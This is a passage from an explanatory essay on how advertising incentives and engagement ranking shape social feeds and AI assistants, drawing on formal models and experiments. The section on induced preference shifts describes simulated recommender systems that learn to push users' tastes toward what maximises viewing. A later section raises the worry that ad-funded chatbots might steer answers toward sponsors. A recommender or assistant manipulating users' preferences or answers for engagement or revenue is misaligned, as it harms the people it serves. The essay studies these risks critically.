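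Since 2025 Meta has offered advertisers a setting called Incremental Attribution, which aims for conversions that Meta's models predict the ad will cause. PPC Land reports that in Meta's tests the setting produced an average of 46% more of these conversions than standard campaigns. Jon Loomer has seen little difference between the two settings, though this is one person's experience rather than a controlled test. Aiming for sales that an ad causes is also different from aiming for slower sales. Ad X fully caused both of its sales, and they were also the fastest.

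### Information, persuasion and trust

A quick response to an ad can be a good decision, even if platforms favour quick responses. In *The Economics of Information* (1961), George Stigler treated advertising as a way to save buyers the cost of searching. Suppose shops charge anything from $100 to $200 for the same lamp, with every price equally likely. A buyer who checks one shop expects to pay $150. The expected lowest price falls to $133 after two shops, $125 after three and $120 after four. If each visit costs $6 in time and fares, a fourth would cost more than it saves, so the buyer stops at three and spends an average of $143, including the visits. An ad that offers the lamp online for $110 saves them $33, so they have little reason to wait.

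A quick purchase can also follow long deliberation. Someone who has spent three weeks comparing sofas might see an ad on the last evening and buy within minutes. The platform would record an immediate success for the ad, even though it contributed little beyond its timing.

In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that producers use advertising to create many of the wants that their products then satisfy. If so, satisfying those wants is poor evidence that people are better off. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that people learn nearly all their wants from others, including the desire to read novels, and that this doesn't make the wants unimportant.

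The same ad can inform one person and persuade another to do something they'll regret, and conversion records don't distinguish these cases. A platform could start to distinguish them with data on returns, complaints and repeat purchases, or by surveying buyers a month later. The argument shows that advertising rewards quick action, but without such data we can't tell how often acting quickly leaves buyers worse off.

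Platforms also have a financial reason to keep users' trust. Meta earned about $17 per daily user from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, or $340 over five years at that rate. If pushier ads raised one quarter's revenue by 5%, or 85 cents per user, Meta would still lose money overall if they drove away more than one user in 400. This gives Meta a strong reason to avoid ads that people can't stand, but a much weaker one to prevent purchases that people regret and blame on the shop or themselves.

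### The indirect incentive on posts

Advertisers don't bid on ordinary posts, so advertising affects the ranking of those posts indirectly. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms* that selling advertising gives companies a reason to encourage frequent visits, long stays and behaviour that reveals people's interests.

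They looked for signs of this by posing as European teenagers on 17 services, each with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union. They found 583 examples of designs that prolong use, which they sorted into four strategies: enticing people, pressuring them, lulling them into continuing, and trapping them by making it hard to stop. Social media platforms used twice as many as the other services, which included shops and Wikipedia. This would be expected if advertising encourages such designs, but social platforms also have more friends, followers and new posts to notify people about. The count also doesn't show how much time each design adds.

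Keeping people on an app is quite different from getting them to act quickly. A platform can sell ads throughout a two-hour lecture, and someone who leaves to buy a sofa stops seeing ads for a while. Platforms have a direct incentive to show ads that prompt the advertiser's chosen action soon enough to record it. They also have an indirect incentive to show posts that keep people watching, returning and responding, which slow, thoughtful material can do too.

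Feeds can still work against reflection by removing decisions. Richards and Hartzog (2024), in *Against Engagement*, cite the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who argues that scrolling is central to TikTok's success. People will watch a video put in front of them even if they would never have clicked on its title, so videos that appeal to their "basest impulses" do relatively well. The same idea appears in formal models that divide a person into an impulsive and a reflective system. Subscription services also have a reason to use such designs if people who watch more are less likely to cancel.

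### Control over attention

Some philosophers object to these designs even when nobody buys anything they regret. James Williams, who worked on advertising at Google before studying philosophy, argued in *Stand Out of Our Light* (2018) that they can pull people away from their own goals at several levels. At the simplest level, a notification interrupts someone writing an email. Repeated over months, such distractions can keep a person from living by their values. Williams worried most about damage to people's capacity to reflect and decide what those values are.

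Timothy Aylsworth and Clinton Castro (2021) argue that people have a duty to themselves to limit their use of such technology, because it threatens their ability to think and act rationally. They describe phone users as prone to having their attention "hijacked at frequent intervals". Vikram Bhargava and Manuel Velasquez (2021) put more of the blame on companies, arguing that a platform that addicts its users exploits them, and also demeans them by using their own activity to make the product harder to leave.

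White (2024), in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, sets out a common argument behind this work as follows:

1. Some things capture people's attention automatically.
2. People cannot prevent this from happening.
3. The persuasive design of online services captures attention in this way.
4. Losing control of one's attention over a long period is harmful.

It would follow that these services harm people by reliably and frequently taking away control of their attention. White thinks this overstates how helpless people are. Psychologists used to divide control of attention between a person's goals and striking things in their surroundings, such as a flashing light. More recent research adds influences such as mood, motivation and past rewards. In a 2011 experiment, Anderson and colleagues taught people to associate a colour with winning money. When the colour later appeared during an unrelated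 search task, it slowed them down, but they still found what they were looking for.

This evidence counts against the claim that people can't resist at all, but the philosophers' worry can hold without that claim. Someone who means to close an app at eleven every night might manage it nine nights in ten when the feed stops, but only six in ten when the next video starts automatically. They would still have some control, but the design would have reduced it. The argument then depends on how large such effects are, which philosophy alone can't settle.

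Tim Hwang, who used to work on AI policy at Google, raises a different objection in *Subprime Attention Crisis* (2020). He argues that targeted advertising mostly fails. White uses his figures to question how far platforms can control anyone:

- The first banner ads, in 1994, had a click-through rate of 44%, while the rate is now below 1%.
- In a 2009 study, about 8% of internet users produced 85% of the clicks on ads.
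- In a 2013 study that covered over a million customers, people aged 20 to 40 hardly responded to online ads, if at all.

White adds industry estimates that about a third of clicks on display ads are fraudulent or accidental.

These figures suggest that talk of mind control is exaggerated, but most are old, and several concern clicks on display ads rather than purchases in today's feeds. An ad can also be profitable when almost everyone ignores it. If 1,000 showings cost $10 and lead to one extra sale with a $30 profit, the advertiser makes back three times what it spent, even though the other 999 showings sold nothing.

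Hwang's objection also has little bearing on time spent in feeds. Someone can ignore every ad on Instagram and still stay up until one in the morning watching videos. As long as advertisers believe their ads work and keep paying, the platform has a reason to keep that person watching. If advertisers came to agree with Hwang, the incentive would weaken, but Meta's 26% growth in advertising revenue gives little sign of that so far.

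White proposes another explanation of the harm, drawing on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. A person might join Twitter to make friends and gradually come to care about their number of followers instead. They could still attend to other things but lose the motivation to, and are then less likely to notice what the number doesn't measure. On this account, a platform can weaken reflection without controlling anyone. White supports this explanation partly with the experiment on rewarded colours, but admits that laboratory tasks differ a great deal from life online.

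### Engagement as a legal wrong

Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, two American law professors, want the law to treat some engagement strategies as wrongs in themselves. They point out that companies can use engagement to avoid ethical questions. If people spend three hours a day on an app, its managers can say that this shows what users prefer and that interfering would be paternalistic. Richards and Hartzog reply that companies can't treat this as a free choice after using behavioural science and constant testing to produce it.

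Under their proposal, a company would commit a wrong if it processed people's data or designed its product in an unfair, deceptive or abusive way to influence their participation in an online service. Participation covers how long people stay, how often they interact and how much they reveal about themselves. The influence need not be hidden, so a company couldn't defend an endless feed just by arguing that users can see it is endless.

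Almost every online service tries to influence how people use it, so much depends on what the words "unfair, deceptive or abusive" cover. Richards and Hartzog accept that much engagement is harmless or good, including getting lost in a film or using an app's reminders to learn a language. They would have courts and lawmakers weigh risks and benefits across the whole population and over time. This makes sense for a design whose effect on any one evening is small, but it leaves companies unsure which designs are allowed.

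Their evidence of harm is uneven. For example, they repeat a claim that the average human attention span fell from twelve seconds in 2000 to eight in 2013, shorter than a goldfish's. The BBC tried to trace this figure in 2017 and found no research behind it. Their argument doesn't depend on this claim, but it does need good evidence that particular designs hurt people.

They would also target the incentive itself, with strict limits on data collection and a ban on surveillance-based advertising. US consumer protection law already forbids unfair and deceptive practices, but a deception case requires a misleading claim that matters to consumers. A company that openly offers a free service in exchange for data and attention may not have made one. They therefore favour a duty of loyalty, which would forbid companies from using people's data or product design against users' best interests.

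### Ads in AI assistants

People who ask an AI assistant which sofa to buy are often partway through a slow comparison that a seven-day window misses. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. By August it had launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats, and how the user has responded to earlier ads. It labels the ads and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers. Advertisers can't see conversations and receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks.

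A month before the test, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promised that ads would not influence answers, that the company would not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and that it would put users' trust ahead of revenue. These promises directly address the indirect incentive. They also matter commercially, because people who suspected ChatGPT of steering them towards sponsors would have less reason to ask it anything, and some of them might otherwise have paid for a subscription.

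OpenAI still has a direct incentive to favour ads that prompt quick action. If it judges ads by clicks, it will learn more from someone who taps at once than from someone who remembers the brand a month later. OpenAI also plans to offer advertisers more goals and ways of paying. If those include paying per purchase made within a short window, the problem of Ad X and Ad Y will arise in ChatGPT too, even if the answers above the ads are independent of them.

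AI assistants might also shorten the time buyers spend comparing products. OpenAI expects that people will soon be able to ask an ad questions before deciding whether to buy. Ten minutes of good questions could replace three weeks of searching and bring the sale within the attribution window. This would help the buyer only if the answers described the sofa's faults as frankly as a neutral review would.

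OpenAI still has some reason to want more conversations, since each one can carry an ad and past chats help it choose which ads to show. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. OpenAI said in March that ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that people rarely dismissed them, but it published no figures. A few weeks of stable trust is also weak evidence of how the incentive will affect the product over several years.

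In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asks how users could trust an assistant to put accuracy before profit if a company trained it to earn advertising revenue. OpenAI says it doesn't let ads affect answers, but users would struggle to check this. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang and colleagues tested chatbots that worked ads into their answers, which OpenAI says it doesn't do. The 179 participants had trouble spotting the ads and rated the answers with unlabelled ads more highly, but they found the ads manipulative once they learned about them.

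Meta can profit from an assistant without putting any ads in it. In October 2025 it announced that, from 16 December, it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to choose posts and ads on its other apps in most countries. Someone who asks Meta AI about hiking might then see hiking groups on Facebook and ads for boots on Instagram. Meta said it would not use conversations about topics such as health, religion or politics to choose ads. Longer and more revealing conversations about other topics benefit Meta for the same reason that time spent in its feeds does, even if every answer is honest.

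## Formal models of when engagement and user welfare diverge

Advertising gives a company a reason to keep people watching, but a company that cared only about its users' happiness could end up with much the same feed, because it is far easier to measure how long people watch than whether they are glad they did. Economists and computer scientists have built several formal models of this problem. The models work from a few assumptions about people, so they can show when higher engagement would leave users worse off, but not how often that happens on Instagram or YouTube.

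### An impulsive system and a reflective one

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest eats nearly all of them, so the host thinks of refilling the bowl. But the host can't tell from the nearly empty bowl whether the guest loved the chips or is hoping that someone will take them away.

Their model treats a person scrolling through a feed as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. If the item appeals to system 1, the person goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective system 2 decides whether to stay, taking into account how the rest of the session is likely to go. System 2 also decides whether to open the app.

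The simplest version needs only one number, p, the chance that an item appeals to system 1. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness". The person always sees one item, has a chance p of going on to a second without thinking, a chance p² of reaching a third in the same way, and so on. The average run before system 2 regains control is therefore:

1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1/(1 − p)

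That is 2 items when p is 0.5 and 10 items when p is 0.9.

To work out whether the person is better off, the full model adds three quantities:

- v is the average value to system 2 of an item it wants to see.
- W is the value of whatever the person would otherwise do in that time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants another. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.

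System 2 wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the person keeps watching for as long as each item appeals to system 1. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, or 1 when p is 0.5 and 9 when p is 0.9. (The runs of 2 and 10 above also count the item at which system 2 regains control.) Each extra item costs the person W in lost time, so:

welfare per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

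items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

In the table below, a video is worth 3 on average, the alternative is worth 1, and q is 0.8, so system 2 wants five videos.

| Chance that a video appeals to system 1 | Videos per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Between the first and third rows, viewing almost triples while the person's benefit falls by nine-tenths. At 0.92, they would expect to watch 11.5 unwanted videos and end up worse off than if they had stayed away, so they stop opening the app. A company that tracked only session length would see steady success until users suddenly went "cold turkey".

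If the company can change only p, which measures how moreish the videos are, the setting that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero welfare. As long as a visit is worth something to the user, the company can raise p slightly and lengthen the visit without driving the user away.

### Why a test of usage isn't enough

Suppose the company tests a new ranking model and finds that the average session grows from five videos to six. The videos may be more moreish, raising p from 0 to 0.5, in which case welfare fell from 10 to 9. Or they may hold system 2's interest for longer, raising q from 0.8 to 0.83, in which case welfare rose from 10 to 12. Session length is the same in both cases, so a larger test would measure the increase more precisely but would not show which explanation is right.

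Engagement and user welfare can diverge even when profit and users' happiness don't conflict. The company in Kleinberg and colleagues' model has no ads to sell and wants to make its users as happy as possible, but it goes wrong because it treats revealed preference as a reliable guide to what people want. They point out that a browser plug-in designed purely to help users would make the same mistake if it re-ranked the feed using the same data. A platform that replaced its ads with a monthly fee would still have the problem if it kept judging its feed by time spent.

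Moreish content can be good for users, because the videos that are hardest to stop watching may also be the most enjoyable. If the average value of a video in the example rose from 3 towards 4 as p rose from 0 towards 1, welfare would peak at about 11.5, when p is 0.55 and the person watches about six videos. As p rose further, sessions would get longer and welfare would fall, until the visit was again worth nothing at nearly 20 videos.

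Engagement can also be a poor guide to user welfare when system 1 plays no part. A person who wants to fix a tap might watch two short lessons worth 5 each, or ten rambling ones worth 1.5 each. If the time spent on each lesson would otherwise be worth 1, the short course leaves them better off by 8 and the long one by 5. A company that judged the courses by the number of lessons watched would prefer the long one.

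Maximising engagement works well when none of the content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest ways for a company to check how close it is to meeting these conditions. It could ask people after long and short sessions how satisfied they were, or how much of the time they had wanted to spend. It could also suggest a break, which should make little difference to someone who still wants to watch but lets someone who has had enough stop. If many people leave at the break, the videos before it were probably moreish.

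Users can also try to train the algorithm. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) extends the two-system approach to a person who chooses what to engage with partly to influence later recommendations. One example is someone who wants calm music while working, on a service that earns more when people listen for longer. If other music would keep them listening for longer, they have to work against the service's incentive in order to get calm music. The problem is much smaller for a student using a chatbot that charges by use, if longer conversations teach them more.

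The two-system result assumes that people sometimes keep using a platform without deciding to, and that system 2's judgement is the right measure of their welfare. Experiments have found self-control problems with social media, which supports the first assumption, but the second is a moral judgement that experiments can't settle. Someone may laugh at silly videos all evening and disapprove the next morning, and it isn't obvious that only the disapproval should count.

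### When creators compete for engagement

So far the company has chosen among existing videos, but creators also respond to the ranking. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models what they would choose to make. Each creator decides how much effort to put into quality, which users like, and how far to use tricks such as sensational headlines, which users dislike. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less effort.

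The platform recommends the post with the highest predicted engagement among those the user would be willing to view. In a simple version:

engagement = quality + tricks

user's benefit = baseline + quality − tricks ÷ tolerance

The baseline is the value of a post with no tricks and no effort put into quality. If the baseline and the tolerance are both 1 and tricks take no effort, three possible posts compare as follows.

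| Post | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clickbait | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Well-researched clickbait | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |

The well-researched clickbait wins. Its creator improved the quality, but then added more tricks until they cancelled the whole benefit and the user was barely willing to view the post. If the platform recommended posts at random, creators would gain nothing from effort, so they would make plain posts and the user would get a benefit of 1.

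Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking always leaves users worse off than random recommendations when all users have the same tolerance and the baseline is positive. This still holds when tricks take effort, provided they take less effort than quality. If the baseline is zero or negative, users get no benefit from either system, because under random recommendations creators do only enough to make a post bearable.

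Engagement ranking can do better or worse than random when there are two groups of users. The researchers found examples where it does better when the groups' tolerances are fairly close together, because creators who make a post just acceptable to the less tolerant group leave the more tolerant group with some benefit. When the tolerances are further apart, engagement ranking can do worse than random.

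The proof depends on creators being able to increase engagement more easily with tricks than with quality, and on users tolerating those tricks until a post is worth nothing to them. The random system also chooses only among posts the user would want to view, whereas a real feed that picked posts at random would contain a lot of spam.

The model also predicts that better posts will contain more tricks. The researchers tested this with survey answers from 1,730 Twitter users about tweets in their feeds, counting likes as a sign of quality and the tweeter's apparent anger as a trick. Angrier tweets got slightly more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in engagement-ranked feeds and 0.09 in chronological ones, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This is weak support, because likes are themselves a form of engagement, and people may like angry tweets more.

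Ranking by engagement can even reduce engagement. When users differ widely, each creator may aim at one small group and have little reason to invest in quality. Immorlica and colleagues give a case with many types of user in which ranking by quality would produce more engagement overall. To rank this way, a company would have to measure quality, which is much harder than counting clicks.

### The favourites a feed never finds

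A feed can also fail people by never showing them what they would like best, even if it doesn't tempt or trick them. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that recommends two items at each visit. Everyone moderately likes the popular items. A few people love the niche items, which slightly annoy everyone else, and the platform doesn't know who those few people are.

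Engagement is a poor guide here. Suppose a popular item is worth 1 to everyone, and a niche item is worth 999 to one user in 1,000 and −1 to the others. If the platform shows two popular items, a user picks one of them about 84% of the time. If it replaces one with a niche item, most users pick something only 76% of the time, while a fan does so almost every time. The swap raises a fan's chance of picking something by at most 16 percentage points, because a user either clicks or doesn't, but the fan's welfare gain keeps growing with how much they value the item.

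If fans of the niche items are rare enough, the platform therefore maximises engagement by showing everyone popular items forever. Besbes and colleagues compare this policy with one that starts with one item of each type and returns to popular items for people who don't seem interested in the niche. The results depend on how much the platform values engagement at the next visit relative to this one. If it values the next visit's engagement at 90% of this one's, the second policy reduces engagement by 1.2% and raises users' welfare by 51%. At 99%, it reduces engagement by 0.12% and raises welfare by 53%.

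A patient platform would lose very little engagement by adopting the better policy, but it doesn't always have a reason to adopt it. With patience at 99%, trying out the niche items would slightly reduce engagement if one user in 1,000 were a fan. It would increase engagement if one in 100 were, because the expected extra visits from fans would make up for annoying everyone else at the start. For any given level of patience, some niches are too small for the search to increase engagement.

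The large gain in welfare depends on the strong assumption that the fewer fans a niche has, the more each of them gains. Without it, ignoring a tiny niche would do little harm overall. The researchers also ran simulations in which the value of niche items varied more smoothly and the platform knew less about users. When few people liked the niche items, showing a mix still raised welfare substantially with almost no loss of engagement.

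### Advertising against subscription

These models compare ways of ranking posts, whereas *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of funding a platform and holds the time people spend on it fixed. Its argument is about what people buy. Ads in the model contain real information, but some users trust them too much.

Suppose a product suits half of all users, and its ad makes a good impression on 70% of the people it suits and 30% of those it doesn't. Out of 1,000 viewers, 500 get a good impression, and the product suits 350 of them. A sophisticated user takes these rates into account and puts the chance that the product suits them at 70% after a good impression and 30% after a bad one. The average across all sophisticated users is still 50%, so the ad helps individuals choose but doesn't increase total sales.

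A naive user underestimates how often an ad makes the wrong product look good. In the extreme case, they think this never happens, so after a good impression they're certain the product is right for them, and after a bad one they put the chance at 23%. Their average estimate rises to about 62%, and they buy more.

In this model, an advertiser will pay only to reach naive users. If everyone is sophisticated, the platform charges a subscription and shows no ads. If naive users are mistaken enough, it drops the fee and shows as many ads as they will tolerate, which drives sophisticated users away. Naive users then buy too much. The extra demand leads the seller to raise its price, so sophisticated users pay more too. Both groups end up worse off than if the platform didn't exist.

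Users gain nothing on balance from a subscription either in the basic model, because the platform has no competitors and charges them the full value of its entertainment. If it can offer both a free version with ads and a paid one without, as YouTube does, it has more reason to use ads, because it no longer loses the sophisticated users. Competition between platforms helps users only partly, since naive users overvalue ads and are less inclined to avoid a service full of them.

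The conclusion depends on over-trust and on demand rising linearly with people's confidence in the product. With other demand curves, an advertiser might pay to reach sophisticated users too, although Acemoglu and colleagues argue that naive users would remain the main source of profit.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They treat the attention that ads take up as a price for using the platform, and estimate how much people mind the ads from an experiment with 1,810 Facebook users. Hiding 82% of the ads increased time on Facebook by only 6%. People are much more sensitive to monetary prices, so in their simulations a subscription would make users worse off while earning the company roughly the same profit.

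The two papers measure different things. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues infer users' welfare from their demand for the platform, which would largely miss the harm from an impulse purchase if users blamed themselves rather than the platform. They also hold the quality of posts constant, so their simulations leave out any harm that advertising does by encouraging clickbait. Their result is good evidence that most people would rather see ads than pay, but it doesn't show that ads leave them better off, because people who trusted ads too much would make the same choice.

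### Changing what people want

A system that plans far enough ahead might gain by changing users' tastes. Suppose someone who likes woodworking would watch three videos a day if shown woodworking, but only two if shown football. A system that maximises today's viewing will show woodworking. But if a month of football would turn this person into a fan who watches five football videos a day, a system that maximises the year's viewing will show football. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, as long as the system learns that showing football early leads to more viewing later.

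In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose preferences changed with what they saw. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning, which can optimise for long-term rewards, pushed users' preferences towards a single point. A recommender that considered only the next choice did the same to a lesser degree, so ignoring long-term rewards doesn't guarantee that a system is safe.

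People's tastes change anyway, so the researchers needed a baseline for these shifts. They estimated how preferences would develop if recommendations were random, and penalised a system for moving users' preferences far from that estimate. The penalised system avoided the most worrying shifts and still produced engagement. But random recommendations are only a rough stand-in for having no recommender, and the penalty would also discourage a system from introducing someone to music they came to love.

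The result holds only if users' preferences respond to recommendations in a way the system can learn, and the system's goal gives no weight to the preferences themselves. Companies including YouTube and Meta have worked on reinforcement learning for recommendations, so the incentive may well exist in practice. But Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences "has yet to be measured". Their evidence comes from simulations, which don't show that any deployed system has learned to manipulate users' preferences.

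### Does the need to keep users solve the problem?

A common reply to these worries is that people stop using products that make them unhappy, so a company that wants to keep its users should want them to be glad they used its product.

The two-system model gives this argument some support. System 1 can prolong a visit, but system 2 decides whether to make one, so return visits give information about system 2's preferences that session length doesn't. Suppose that 1,000 people face the earlier example, with alternatives spread evenly between 0.5 and 3 per video. When p is 0, all of them visit and they watch 5,000 videos in total. When p is 0.9, the average visit grows from 5 videos to 14, but only about 230 people still come, and total viewing falls to 3,200. A company that counted everyone, including those who stayed away, would see that raising p was a mistake.

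The result changes if people have few good alternatives. If those alternatives are worth between 0.5 and 1, all 1,000 people keep visiting when p is 0.9, and total viewing rises to 14,000 even though each person benefits much less. The need to retain users protects them only when enough of them are close to leaving. Even then, it only stops the company from making visits worse than nothing, so visits can still be much worse than they could be.

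The argument is therefore strongest when people can predict how a visit will go, have good alternatives, and can leave without losing touch with their friends. The company also has to run its tests long enough to notice that users have left. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that engagement ranking may fail to keep users in the long run where several platforms compete. But Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found little sign that people moved between Facebook and its competitors, even after large changes in the number or relevance of ads.

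System 2 doesn't always decide whether to visit, either. A friend may send someone a video that opens the feed, or a notification may arrive at a weak moment. People who underestimate how long they will stay may also keep returning to an app that leaves them worse off each time.

Some of the other harms wouldn't show up in retention. A person who has never seen the niche videos they would love doesn't know what they're missing. A naive buyer may think the ads are useful and happily return. If a system did make people's tastes easier to satisfy, retention would probably improve, and the company could take that as a sign that it was serving them well.

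## Experiments and audits on the ads people see

Since 2013, Facebook has kept ads out of the feeds of a random 0.5% of its users. Comparing them with everyone else is the most direct test yet of how ads affect people, because both groups use the same app. Other researchers have changed how many ads people see or how well the ads suit them, and some have checked who sees harmful ads. There is fairly good evidence on how much people mind ads, but much less on whether they are glad they bought what the ads led them to buy.

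### Nine years without ads

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, used this long-running holdout to test whether ads make Facebook less valuable to its users. In March and April 2022 they offered money to 53,083 people in 13 countries, some from each group, to leave Facebook for a month.

Each person saw one offer, picked at random from nine amounts between $5 and $100, and could only accept or refuse it. This avoids asking people to name a price, which they might inflate to get a better deal. Someone who would want at least $30 has no reason to refuse $40 or accept $20. The researchers said that a few of those who accepted, chosen at random, would actually get the offer. Meta emailed 381 people, 170 took up the offer, and 113 stayed away for the month and received the money.

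No single answer reveals what Facebook is worth to a person, so the researchers estimated the typical value from how refusals fell as the offers rose:

chance of refusing = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × ln(offer)))

Here b is negative, because people refuse larger offers less often. The median valuation, the offer that half of people would refuse, is e^(−a/b). If a were 3.4 and b were −1, for example, the median would be $30, while 75% of people would refuse $10 and 23% would refuse $100.

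The actual medians were $31.95 for people without ads and $31.04 for people with them. A gap of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.43). Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that they had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $3.18 a month, or about 10% of Facebook's value to the median user. Their 95% confidence interval runs from ads lowering the median by $3.06 to ads raising it by $1.25. (The paper labels this interval the other way round, but only this reading fits the two medians.)

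By coincidence, $3.18 was also Facebook's average monthly revenue per user worldwide in early 2022. The study therefore can't rule out that ads cost the median user almost as much as Facebook earned from the average one. In the United States and Canada, though, Facebook earned about $16 per user a month, so a $3 cost would be small by comparison.

Seeing ads reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 9.4%, perhaps because the ads sent them to other sites or replaced posts that would have kept them there longer. They still valued Facebook about as much as people who saw no ads. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that any annoyance was small or that benefits such as finding useful products made up for it.

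### What a valuation leaves out

Four of the paper's seven authors worked at Meta and had a financial interest in the company. A fifth used to work there, and the other two had received unrestricted gifts from it. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment, so its credibility depends partly on Meta's data and on the researchers' advance registration of the 2022 survey.

People without ads were also more likely to answer the survey: 3.1% of those who saw the invitation completed it, compared with 2.4% of those with ads. If people irritated by ads were less willing to respond, the respondents with ads would seem more content than their group as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues weighted the answers to match Facebook's users in each country. After weighting, only two of 18 background characteristics differed significantly between the groups, both by small amounts, but unmeasured differences in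 irritation could remain.

The researchers found little sign that ads had driven the most irritated people off Facebook before the survey. The median respondent in each group had belonged to Facebook for more than 11 years, and the medians differed by only 11 days. It is slightly puzzling that the paper describes the no-ads group as never having seen ads in their feeds, since memberships this long mean at least half of them joined before the experiment began.

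A more serious limit is that the amount someone would accept to leave Facebook isn't a measure of wellbeing. A person might demand a high price because all their friends are there, or because they can't imagine an evening without it. The valuation also misses purchases that people regret but blame on themselves. The abstract of the published version more accurately calls the outcome users' valuation of Facebook, rather than "welfare gains" as in the working paper's abstract.

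The median can also hide large losses among a few people. If one user in 100 lost $500 to a fraudulent ad, the average loss would be $5 per user, but the median valuation would hardly change even if every victim decided Facebook was worthless.

The experiment also can't test how advertising funding affects the platform itself, because the platform was ad-funded for both groups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that if nobody saw ads, the products on sale, their prices and the posts on Facebook would all change. They think at least some of these wider effects count in favour of ads.

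### Ads meant for somebody else

*Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* reports a Facebook experiment that hid most ads from one group of users. An earlier account of the experiment, in Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2025), *Essays on Economics of Media*, also describes a second group who still saw ads, but ones aimed at other people.

The researchers recruited 1,825 American adults to install a browser extension. After six weeks of recording, the extension began replacing picture ads in one group's feeds with ads that Facebook had recently shown to any of the participants. In the comparison group, it replaced each ad with itself, so both groups had the same delays and restrictions and differed only in how well the ads fitted them.

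People clicked 0.25 SD less on the badly matched ads. Over 19 weeks they also spent 13% less time on Facebook (1.7 minutes a day) and saw 12% fewer posts and comments. By comparison, hiding most of the ads raised time on Facebook by only about 5% in the first six weeks. This suggests that people may mind irrelevant ads more than they mind ads in general, and counts against the idea that targeting benefits only advertisers.

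The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev used a more cautious method that accounts for similarities between the same person's days, the effects on time and posts were no longer statistically significant. The extension worked only on desktop computers, which accounted for about half of the participants' Facebook use. Neither hiding nor replacing ads measurably changed how much money people wanted in return for giving up social media for four weeks.

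Even a solid effect on time wouldn't show that targeting is good for people. The essay acknowledges in a footnote that its analysis leaves out impulse buying and regret after a purchase.

### How many ads will people put up with?

The music service Pandora ran a much larger experiment on the number of ads, which Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*. For 21 months from June 2014, Pandora varied the ads heard by almost 35 million listeners. It set three, four or six breaks an hour, with an average of one, one and a half or two ads in each. The groups differed less than these settings suggest, because Pandora couldn't always find an advertiser to fill a slot and the experiment covered only its mobile app. The group with the most ads heard 84% more per hour than the group with the fewest.

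Each extra ad per hour reduced listening on Pandora in the final month by 2.1%. About 40% of this loss came from people who had stopped using the service, and most of the rest came from people listening on fewer days. Those who listened on a given day cut their time only slightly. More ads also led more people to pay $4.99 a month for the ad-free version.

The effect took 12 to 15 months to level off, and by then it was three times as large as in the first month or two. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a later Pandora experiment on more than seven million users, in which listening also took more than a year to settle. A company that judges a new ad policy after a month could therefore badly underestimate how many people the policy will put off.

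Even so, the long-run effect is small, and the three experiments roughly agree on its size.

| Experiment | Difference in ads | Length | Approximate change in use for 10% more ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook holdout | None in the feed, against the usual number | Up to 9 years | −0.9% |
| Facebook browser extension | 86% fewer on desktop | 6 weeks | −0.6% |
| Pandora | 84% more in the highest group than in the lowest | 21 months | −0.7% |

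If Pandora played 10% more ads per hour and lost 0.7% of its listening, it would still play about 9% more ads in total. The risk of losing users therefore does little to limit the number of ads, unless advertisers pay much less for each ad or ad quality also drops. This weakens the argument that companies will protect users because they need to keep them, at least where the harm comes from advertising.

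### Are targeted products good buys?

The advertising industry argues that limits on targeting would hurt consumers as well as businesses. Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti examine this argument in *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads*. Targeted ads do get more clicks, but Acquisti points out in the slides *Behavioral advertising and consumer welfare* that the clicks mainly show that the ads save people effort in searching. Someone may click on an ad for a lamp because it saves them from looking for one, and still pay more than they would have after five minutes of looking.

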